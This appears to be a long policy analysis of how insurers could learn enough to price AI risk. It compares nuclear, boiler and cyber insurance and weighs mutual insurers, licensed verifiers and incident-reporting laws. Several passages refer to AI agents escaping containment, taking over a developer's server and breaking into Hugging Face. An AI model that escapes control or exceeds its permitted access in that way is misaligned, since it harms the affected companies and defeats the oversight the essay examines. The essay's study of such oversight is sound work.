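An insurer could instead keep the one-year policy and test the system repeatedly during it. AIUC-1, for example, requires tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits, with time between them for the customer to fix any problems. Customers that didn't would face a change in premium or lose the chance to renew.

Retests reveal a change only after it has happened, and can miss a temporary one. If a fault lasts 30 days and tests are 91 days apart, the chance of a test taking place during the fault is about one in three. Monthly tests would detect more faults, but a thorough evaluation by METR usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs involved could in theory finish in a day.

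Testers also have to update their tests as models improve, which makes the results harder to compare. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes after METR revised its tasks and changed its testing software. An insurer that saw only the two figures might conclude that OpenAI had improved the model. The insurer could avoid this mistake by running the old and new tests side by side once before dropping the old ones.

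If the developer submitted each new version for retesting before releasing it, the insurer could get advance warning and agree a price before the old version disappeared. A deployer usually can't offer this, because its supplier decides who may test an unreleased model.

Telemetry can show changes between tests. Trout and colleagues want model developers and cloud companies to give insurers data on their business customers, much as cloud companies already do for cyber insurers. The data could include which model version a customer uses, whether the supplier's content filter is on and how often the supplier blocks requests. They could also show that a customer-service agent had started giving financial advice, which the customer might not think to report.

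This would help most with deployers. If a supplier replaced a model overnight, the insurer could learn which customers were affected even if none of them had noticed. But the supplier would have to build the system, protect its customers' data and agree to report to an insurer it may have no contract with. It would also have to record changes to settings and prompts, because a version number alone would not reveal changes like those to Claude Code.

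Insurers can monitor public information without a supplier's help. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* describes insurers using AI to scan news, claims trends and customers' public activities throughout the policy. This monitoring can detect an announced release, but not a private plan or an unannounced change to a prompt.

Better records can also lead to new disputes. Browne Jacobson expects logs to help show which version was running and who approved a change, but warns that gaps in the logs or known problems visible in the data could become grounds for contesting a claim. A policy should therefore specify what the insurer may do when the data show a change, such as raising the premium after 30 days' notice.

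When an insurer covers the developer itself, telemetry on the developer's customers would not include internal prototypes like the one OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face break-in. The developer would have to report on those itself. It could send its release calendar through the same channel, but the data Trout and colleagues list describe only what customers and models have already done.

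## Have insurers closed a gap like this before?

Insurers have often covered machines that their customers' engineers understood far better than the insurers did. For steam boilers and electrical equipment, insurers hired or funded their own engineers. In nuclear power, they also came to rely on plant operators inspecting one another. Cyber insurers mostly sent out questionnaires, and scholars still argue about how much insurers learned from them.

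### Boilers and electrical equipment

Steam boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America, and the people who ran a factory's boiler knew its condition much better than an insurer did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and the company could refuse to cover a boiler until the owner repaired it.

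The physics of boilers made the inspectors' job easier. An engineer can fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level and look for leaks. A boiler that holds at that pressure will almost certainly hold at its working pressure. AI testers have no equivalent test, because a model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easy one. Boilers also wear out slowly, so an inspector's findings stay useful for months.

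Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with the new fire hazard from electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues describe how UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. No law required the certificate, but retailers and insurers came to expect it, and building codes and courts later relied on UL's standards. One laboratory test could serve the insurers of every building that used the product. Testing a widely used AI model could save as much duplicated work, but the model, unlike a certified lamp, can change after the test.

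UL's process was also slow by AI standards. In 1995, it investigated devices that cut the power when faulty wiring starts to spark. It published a standard for them in 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required them from 1999. If the length of task that coding agents can manage doubles every four months, it would double 12 times during a four-year process like this one.

### How nuclear insurers learned about reactors

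American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accidents on which to base a price. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, specified who would be liable and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital in an association, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which covers harm to people and property outside the plant.

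ANI inspects each site and turns the findings into an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings. ANI's engineers therefore seem to detect real differences between plants, although they may have learned of some from the Commission's reports. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether the factor also predicts claims.

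The industry changed its approach after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water, much as happened later at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators recovered in time, but word of the near miss stayed with a few people and never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who could have used it to prevent the accident.

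Later in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread such lessons. They had also discovered how much damage to their own plants was uninsured, and they set up a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders) to cover more of it. That insurer is now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

INPO's inspection teams include staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room. They report to the plant's management in confidence and give the plant an overall grade. The operators authorise INPO to share its evaluations with NEIL, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The public doesn't see the evaluations. An operator can therefore admit a weakness to people who understand it, and its insurer finds out without the press or a rival's lawyers reading the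 report. AI insurers lack a confidential intermediary like INPO.

Operators had a strong reason to accept these inspections. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned the public against every plant, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1996 history of the system *Hostages of Each Other*. NEIL's members also pay for one another's accidents through their shared insurer.

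Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40 percent depending on what engineers found. On a hypothetical premium of $1 million, that would be $400,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about that much in ten hours, at an assumed power price of $40 per megawatt-hour. The discount is therefore better evidence of what insurers know than of why operators became more careful. Serious incidents did fall sharply after 1979, and Trout and colleagues give INPO and the mutual much of the credit. But the regulator also tightened its rules in those years.

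### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout argues that insurers can price a catastrophe with little data, citing a 1981 study that used nuclear insurance premiums to infer the accident risk insurers had assumed. It found that they were charging as if a reactor core would suffer serious damage once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government report, the Rasmussen report, had estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' figure was 50 times higher, though Trout describes the difference as two orders of magnitude. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers were closer to the truth than the Rasmussen report.

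The accident record partly supports that. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. The chance of at least one serious accident by then was about 71 percent if the insurers' figure of one in 400 was right, and 2.5 percent if the government's was. But a true rate of one in 2,000 would have given a 22 percent chance, so a single accident cannot show that the insurers' figure was accurate.

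The insurers' estimate looks less accurate against the longer record. American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, over which the insurers' rate implies at least ten serious accidents and the government's about 0.2. There have been one or two, depending on whether the count includes a smaller partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966. By this measure, the insurers' figure was five to ten times too high and the government's was too low by a similar factor. The comparison is a little unfair to the insurers, because plants became safer after 1979 and a price set around 1980 could not have allowed for that.

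A premium is also an imperfect guide to what an insurer believes. An insurer that charges $2,500 a year for each $1 million of cover seems to expect a total loss once in 400 years. But if half of the premium pays for inspections, capital and a margin for uncertainty, the insurer expects one only once in 800 years. And if the 1981 study used premiums set after March 1979, the insurers had already seen the accident that made their estimates look accurate.

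The insurers were clearly right to distrust the official estimate, and charging a lot for an uncertain risk kept them profitable. But they never carried the whole risk. By Trout's account, they now pass less of it to reinsurers than they used to, but ANI's maximum payout has barely risen since 1957 after inflation. They succeeded in pricing the first layer of a catastrophe, with government backing.

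Insurers did much worse with terrorism than with nuclear power, where they had known from the start that a core could melt. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold after the attacks. Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail on "unknown unknowns", dangers they never considered.

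This distinction is easier to draw after a loss than before. An AI insurer can list an escaped model as a known danger, but before July 2026 it would probably not have listed anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

### What cyber insurers did instead

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for those measures and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could.

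Schwarcz and Wolff, who also worked on the study of legal privilege in cyber breaches, argue that this never happened. Checking a large company's network takes time and specialist skill, so insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires, which could not show how well a company had set up its defences. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security could expect to pay much the same as a careless rival of the same size.

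Competition made this hard to change. Insurers were competing for customers in a growing market, and those that paid for thorough inspections had higher costs than those that didn't. They also had to contend with criminals, who change their methods when companies improve their defences. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers and led to large premium increases. In 2022, the US government passed a law to collect incident reports itself.

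In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues for "engagement and intervention" rather than "blind optimism". Trout relies mostly on loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums, to show that cyber insurers have done better than their critics claim. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year was only 32.4 percent. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, when staff suddenly had to work from home and criminals exploited the confusion.

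Both points are weaker than they look. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion of the NotPetya losses under property policies, so nearly half of the total isn't evidence of how well insurers had priced cyber policies. And if the ransomware surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't have started it. Counting the worst two years as a different kind of failure also makes the rest of the record look better than it was.

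The two sides disagree less about pricing than this exchange suggests. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that pricing on revenue and industry may be enough to keep insurers solvent. Trout accepts that good loss ratios across a whole market are weak evidence that insurers can price each customer, and that exclusions and low limits helped to keep the business profitable. Cyber insurers seem to have learned the loss distribution well enough to make money in most years, but they learned much less about which applicants were safe.

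### The best quartile of insurers

Trout and colleagues offer newer evidence that some cyber insurers do know their customers. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged about 29 percent over several years. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues infer that careful selection, required security controls and advice to customers reduced losses.

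But the groups are ranked by loss ratio, so the best quarter has to look better than the worst. If all 20 insurers were equally skilled and their loss ratios differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would still average about 53 points below the worst five. That much variation is plausible for a small insurer. If an insurer collects €100 million in premiums, a single unexpected claim of €20 million raises its loss ratio by 20 points.

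The wider gap in 2020 is also weak evidence of skill. If claims rose by 40 percent at every insurer and premiums stayed the same, a 53-point gap would widen to 74 points without any insurer having outperformed another.

An insurer can also achieve a low loss ratio by charging too much or covering too little. Trout wrote in a 2025 article that a ratio below 40 percent suggests overpricing, and the average for the best quarter of insurers is well below that. A better test would be whether the same insurers stay in the best quarter year after year while charging similar prices for similar cover. Trout and colleagues name two specialists with low reported ratios, Beazley and Corvus, that combine insurance with extensive security services. That fits their argument, but two firms chosen after they had succeeded can't establish it.

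### German losses

The other figure comes from Germany, where cyber losses among insured companies rose by about 70 percent over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. Trout and colleagues call the source a survey of German businesses. They took the comparison from Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which attributes it to insurance industry figures and has a footnote that leads to charts from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association.

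Losses rose by 70% for insured companies and 250% for the economy. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, though, because insurers normally count what their policies cover, while an estimate of the economic damage from cybercrime can include losses that no policy would pay for.

Companies that buy insurance may also have been improving their security faster anyway. An Allianz manager says that buyers "tend to be risk aware" and are more willing to invest in security. If insured companies increased their security spending more than others did, the two groups' losses would grow at different rates even without insurers giving advice or requiring precautions. Allianz Commercial also credits the insurers, since many of these precautions are a condition of cover.

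Attackers may also have widened the gap. Michael Daum, head of cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says that criminals are moving from well-protected large companies to weaker ones, and that incident responders are mostly dealing with smaller and uninsured firms. If attackers skip a protected company and hit a weaker one instead, comparing the two exaggerates how many attacks the protection prevented.

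An insurer that chooses safer customers may not have prevented any attacks, but it must have learned to recognise which customers are safer. If careful companies simply buy insurance more often, the insurer gets good results without learning anything. The German figures can't separate these explanations. Comparing an insurer's initial risk scores with later claims could, provided the insurer also covered some applicants it had judged risky.

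Cyber insurers appear to have learned some useful things from their claims. Allianz Commercial found that in more than 80 percent of its claims above €1 million, the customer's decisions contributed significantly to the size of the loss. In its example, a manufacturer with 2,000 employees would lose about €20,000 if it caught an attack early and about €20 million if the attacker took over its whole network. Insurers have also started to agree on minimum security measures and to scan customers' systems from outside during the policy, which a questionnaire can't do. In 2021, several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, a company to share their data, nearly two decades after California's breach notification law helped create the market.

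### Conditions that mattered

| Condition | Nuclear power | Cyber insurance | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policyholders | A few dozen operators | Many thousands of businesses | A handful |
| Time to develop, deploy and learn from a product | About 50 years | Attackers can change methods within months | About eight months for an AI agent |
| Inspectors' access | Site visits by insurers and peers | Questionnaires and outside scans | By invitation |
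| Shared data | Incidents and peer evaluations since 1979 | Some large insurers since 2021 | Mostly public incidents |
| Insurers' own money | A growing share of a capped risk | About half of premiums go to reinsurers | Low limits |

AI developers resemble nuclear operators most in that there are few of them. An insurer can't spend $20,000 inspecting a small business that pays a $5,000 premium, which helps explain why cyber insurers relied on questionnaires. It can afford a serious inspection of a customer that pays several million dollars. A small group can also put pressure on its weakest member, as nuclear operators did. But five developers will produce few claims to learn from, however well insurers inspect them. Deployers are numerous enough to produce claims, but most of them will be as hard to inspect as cyber insurance customers.

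Pace of change is the condition AI developers most clearly fail. A reactor's basic design stays the same for decades, so an inspector can build on what the last one found, while an AI model may no longer be in use by the next visit. But much of what INPO examines is how people run the plant, including how they train, follow procedures and respond to alarms, and those habits change more slowly than models do. Before the Hugging Face attack, even inspectors from another developer who knew little about the particular model might have noticed that warnings inside OpenAI weren't reaching the right people.

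AI insurers would first need developers to let them inspect. Nuclear insurers were well placed to insist on inspections because the law required operators to carry insurance and no rival pool would cover them without one. A cyber insurer that insisted on an inspection could lose the customer. AI developers can likewise buy a small policy or insure themselves. OpenAI set limits on what METR could investigate, and an insurer that offers little cover has little power to demand more access than METR had.

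Anaesthesia shows that shared data can help reduce harm when firms have an incentive to supply it. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential records of finished claims to find out what was injuring patients, and doctors who followed the resulting advice paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved over that period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the shared claims, but they helped to show where the equipment would be useful.

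Trout and colleagues argue that AI companies should find it easier to share data than victims of cyberattacks do, because data on how often a model invents facts doesn't help attackers or identify customers. This is true of routine errors but less true of the near misses from which an insurer would learn most about a catastrophe. A record of how agents escaped from a test could help someone repeat the escape, and a lawyer would want to keep it confidential.

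Insurers also need enough money at stake to justify employing people who understand the technology. Suppose an insurer sells a $50 million policy to each of five developers and charges 5 percent of the limit each year. It collects $12.5 million a year, from which it must pay its engineers and build a reserve against $250 million of possible claims. Nuclear operators share the cost of inspection by funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations through membership dues. AI developers could fund a similar body long before insurers sold them enough cover for premiums alone to support one.

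## Could a mutual insurer, licensed verifiers or reporting laws supply the missing information?

An insurer can ask a developer for its incident logs and release plans but can't force it to hand them over. Legislators could make developers insure one another through a mutual insurer, whose owners would already understand the technology. They could also license outside verifiers to examine developers, or order developers to report to the government. The verifiers' findings and the developers' reports would mostly go to regulators, so an insurer would still have to get the information from the regulators or the developer.

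### Trout's compulsory mutual

In the 2025 article, Trout proposes a law requiring only the few developers of the most capable models to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Trout expects little from a broader law with coverage limits of about $100 million, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and wait to learn about the other risks from claims.

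No insurer sells a $2 billion policy of this kind. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but probably not much more than $500 million. Developers would therefore have to form a mutual. If they couldn't agree on one, the government would make conventional insurers cover them through a joint pool, at a higher price. Trout prefers the mutual partly because developers have nearly all the relevant expertise and could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear operators do.

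If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent, each would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. The higher figure is about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Together they would pay $600 million to $1 billion a year, so one full $2 billion loss would use up two to just over three years of premiums. If the members shared that loss equally, the rivals of the developer that caused it would pay four fifths, which gives them a strong reason to want that developer inspected.

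Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, which insures only its parent. A captive has no information gap with its parent, but outsiders learn nothing from the arrangement. The captive shares its parent's overconfidence and its hurry to beat competitors, and it has little to lose from a poor credit rating because it has no other customers. Trout also lists lighter information-sharing requirements among the reasons companies set up captives. If the largest developers used them, smaller ones would have nobody to share the risk with.

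A complete ban may be stricter than necessary, because a captive can buy reinsurance and a reinsurer would want evidence before risking its own money. The law could accept captives that passed half of every loss to unrelated reinsurers. But half of $2 billion is $1 billion, twice the amount at which Trout expects the market to fail.

### Rivals as inspectors

In 1979, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so one could admit a weakness to another without losing customers. But AI developers compete for the same customers. An engineer lent to the mutual by one developer might learn from a rival's logs which experiments had worked. To guard against this, the mutual could use only permanent staff and tell each member only its own grades and prices. Even so, a member that saw the annual accounts could subtract its own premium to find the total the other four paid. A sudden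 rise in that total would suggest that one of them had built something more dangerous.

Antitrust law would probably not prevent a mutual from setting joint prices and sharing claims data, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields US insurers from much federal antitrust law, as Trout notes. The Act does not exempt boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer. It also might not protect a mutual that refused to cover a member until the member delayed a release. Because the insurance would be compulsory, the member's competitors would in effect be deciding when it could sell its product, and a court might not regard that as insurance.

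Members could also make the same mistakes. A mutual that saw every developer's estimate of a risk could average out their individual errors, but not an error they all shared. If every estimate were half the true figure, the mutual's would be too. Trout thinks developers underestimate rare disasters, which is a reason not to let them price those disasters alone. The proposed law would require the mutual to earn a high financial-strength rating from an outside agency, and could require it to search systematically for new threats. Trout and colleagues add that the mutual should work with conventional insurers and reinsurers, though it can't expect them to supply most of the capital.

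Trout also argues that a mutual that is the only insurer could limit claims by keeping the industry's normal practice undemanding, because courts applying negligence law tend to judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry. The mutual would also have less interest in safety research that might raise the standard. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

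Insurers of deployers carry most of the industry's exposure to AI agents, and a mutual would do little for these insurers unless it shared what it learned with them.

### Licensed verifiers

CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards. The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea, sponsored the research. CSIS cites the precedent of the SAFETY Act of 2002, which gives makers of antiterrorism technology some protection from lawsuits once the government has vetted their product.

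Connecticut enacted a version of the licensed-verifier proposal in June 2026. From July 2027, the state may license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot. The state will decide which harms deployments must prevent, and the verifiers will work out how to test for them. A business whose system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues. The pilot should help the insurers of deployers, but it places no obligations on developers.

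A bill pending in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a company was not liable for harms in the category a verifier had checked. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hid risks discovered later.

That rule could mislead insurers. In the earlier four-factor example, ten paid claims made up the expected loss of $4 million. If the presumption defeated eight of the ten claims, the expected loss would fall to $800,000 without preventing any incidents. An insurer could reasonably charge less, but someone who judged safety by claims would conclude that verification had made the product five times safer.

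In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee. According to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would continually assess the developers with the highest revenue and spending. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft from June. According to CSIS, that draft would require large developers to hire a verifier within a year and have an audit every six months. The verifier would see unredacted documents, subject to trade-secret protections, and the government could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major model change.

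Cybersecurity Dive reports that the verifiers would send their audits to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Insurers could still benefit, because they would know that every large developer had an audit report. They could ask for the report and treat a refusal as a warning.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also require outside evaluators to assess developers, but would not require the evaluators to be licensed. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to notify the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

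Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators would certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Insurers could limit that race by rejecting reports from evaluators they did not trust. A mutual that every developer had to join could do this, but an insurer offering a $50 million policy could not, because a developer could go without the policy. A public licence for evaluators is therefore most useful while insurance is scarce.

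The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act would override similar laws. Under either bill, insurers could lose a state's reporting rules and would depend on what replaced them. Anthropic has called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it will revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by the company's head of federal affairs, who added that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Hashim is mostly critical of the draft but considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment. Those provisions cover the kind of event that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

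### Who pays, and who answers for mistakes?

The law professor Gabriel Weil extends the comparison with credit rating agencies to verifiers, arguing that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for lenient ones. CSIS replies that verifiers, unlike rating agencies, would need a public licence, and that the state measures bar verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them.

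These rules do not remove the main temptation, which is to be lenient with developers to keep their business. A verifier with five customers paying $3 million each would lose a fifth of its income if one left, whether or not its staff owned shares. The regulator could assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act relies on oversight, including a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office on whether auditors remain independent. Fathom emphasises that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. That would discourage carelessness about common failures, but a verifier could misjudge rare catastrophes for years before anyone found out.

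The June draft would also shield verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Without some protection, a firm earning $3 million from an audit might face a claim for $2 billion, so few firms would accept the work. With complete protection, a careless verifier would risk only its licence, while an insurer that relied on its report would pay the claims. A sensible compromise would make verifiers liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of the fee. If the limit were ten times the fee, the verifier in this example would risk $30 million, which is enough to make it careful and which it could probably insure.

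### What reporting laws give insurers

California's SB 53 requires major developers to tell the government what safeguards they have, and it protects whistleblowers. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo outside audits. CSIS writes that New York's RAISE Act also requires audits, but IAPP treats the audit requirement as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of New York and California.

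The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk uses of AI, and it also requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. But Trout and colleagues point out that much of the reported information will reach only the authorities.

Insurers may learn from these provisions what safeguards a developer says it has and, if the authorities or the developer tell them, that a serious incident has occurred. They do not learn about planned releases, minor near misses or the number of uses, which is the first factor in the expected loss. For the second factor, they have only a partial count of incidents.

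The length of a reporting deadline can matter a great deal, as the events before the Hugging Face break-in show. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its servers. A 72-hour rule covering that discovery would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The June draft allowed 15 days for most incidents, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, so the report would not have been due until 20 July. The FRONTIER Act shortens the period to 72 hours. But a deadline helps only if the developer recognises an event as reportable, and OpenAI's leaders might not have done so.

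Even a report filed on 8 July would not have warned an insurer that signed a policy on 10 July, because the report would have gone to the government. The insurer could have asked OpenAI for copies of everything it had filed. A developer might refuse because people suing it could then demand those copies. CSIS wants Congress to protect incident reports from such demands, and a law could extend the protection to copies given to insurers.

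Governments may also have information to offer. Private evaluators cannot produce summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could share such scores as part of a deal in which it covers the largest AI losses.

### A shared incident database

Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want a voluntary database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and compulsory reporting of severe incidents. They model the voluntary part on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who file them get some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year.

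The database that Trout and colleagues propose would record the model, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the cause and, where possible, logs. That would help insurers estimate the size of losses, for which public records are poor. The list of fields does not include how often people used the system, so insurers could count failures but not calculate a failure rate. The database would also miss an agent's plausible wrong answers if nobody noticed them.

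Removing developers' names from incident reports encourages honesty but limits what an insurer can learn. Suppose two developers each have 100 near misses, and one reports 80 while the other reports ten. If insurers could see the names, they might charge the more honest developer more. Without names, they can study what goes wrong across the industry but can't judge a particular applicant. The largest developers would also be hard to keep anonymous, since only a few companies could have written a detailed account of an escape by an unreleased model.

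Trout and colleagues argue that voluntary reports will not be enough, because developers are unlikely to share near misses that could damage their reputations. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also want regulators to require standardised incident data. Insurers could start by pooling their own claims data. US antitrust law allows this, but insurers have historically kept data to themselves in new markets, hoping to price more accurately than their rivals.

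Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, think insurers can manage without this help. They argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as cyber insurance did. CSIS replies that better information would bring that market years sooner. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about deployers' ordinary errors, because those claims will accumulate anyway. But a developer's rare disasters will produce too few claims for insurers to learn from, even with a database.

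### Three routes compared

| Route | What it could reveal | Who would learn it | How soon | Enough to set a price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Logs, near misses, usage and release plans | The mutual's staff, and members to some extent | Continuously, once the mutual exists | The closest of the three, though rare losses would still be guesses |
| Licensed verifiers | Whether a developer meets a standard, and weaknesses in its controls | The government, and insurers if the developer shares the report | Every six months under the June draft | Only with the full report and usage figures |
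| Reporting laws | Safeguards and serious incidents | Mostly governments | Within 72 hours for critical incidents in Illinois | No |
| Shared database (one use of such reports) | Common failures, their causes and costs | Insurers and researchers | After enough reports accumulate | For deployers' ordinary errors, if it adds usage |

If public inspectors did this work well, insurers might stop making their own inquiries. That would sometimes help, since a developer would not have to answer the same question for ten insurers. But if every insurer relied on one verifier, a single mistake could lead all of them to charge too little.

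Insurers also need to know more than whether a developer meets a public standard. A verifier decides whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and two developers could both pass with expected losses of $4 million and $40 million a year. An insurer that charged them the same premium would lose money on the second, so it would still have a reason to investigate further. CSIS similarly argues, in reply to Weil, that an insurer that uses a verifier's report still has its own money at stake. The record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers' incentive to investigate can be weak when premiums comfortably exceed claims.

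Trout considers the opposite danger, that effective private inspection could discourage governments from developing their own expertise. Trout answers that private inspection and government expertise can support each other, because private inspectors work harder when they expect the government to step in if they fail. They could also divide the work. A public audit might establish that a developer's monitoring tools raise alerts when they should, and the insurer could then ask how many alerts there were last month, who read them and whether anyone stopped the test.
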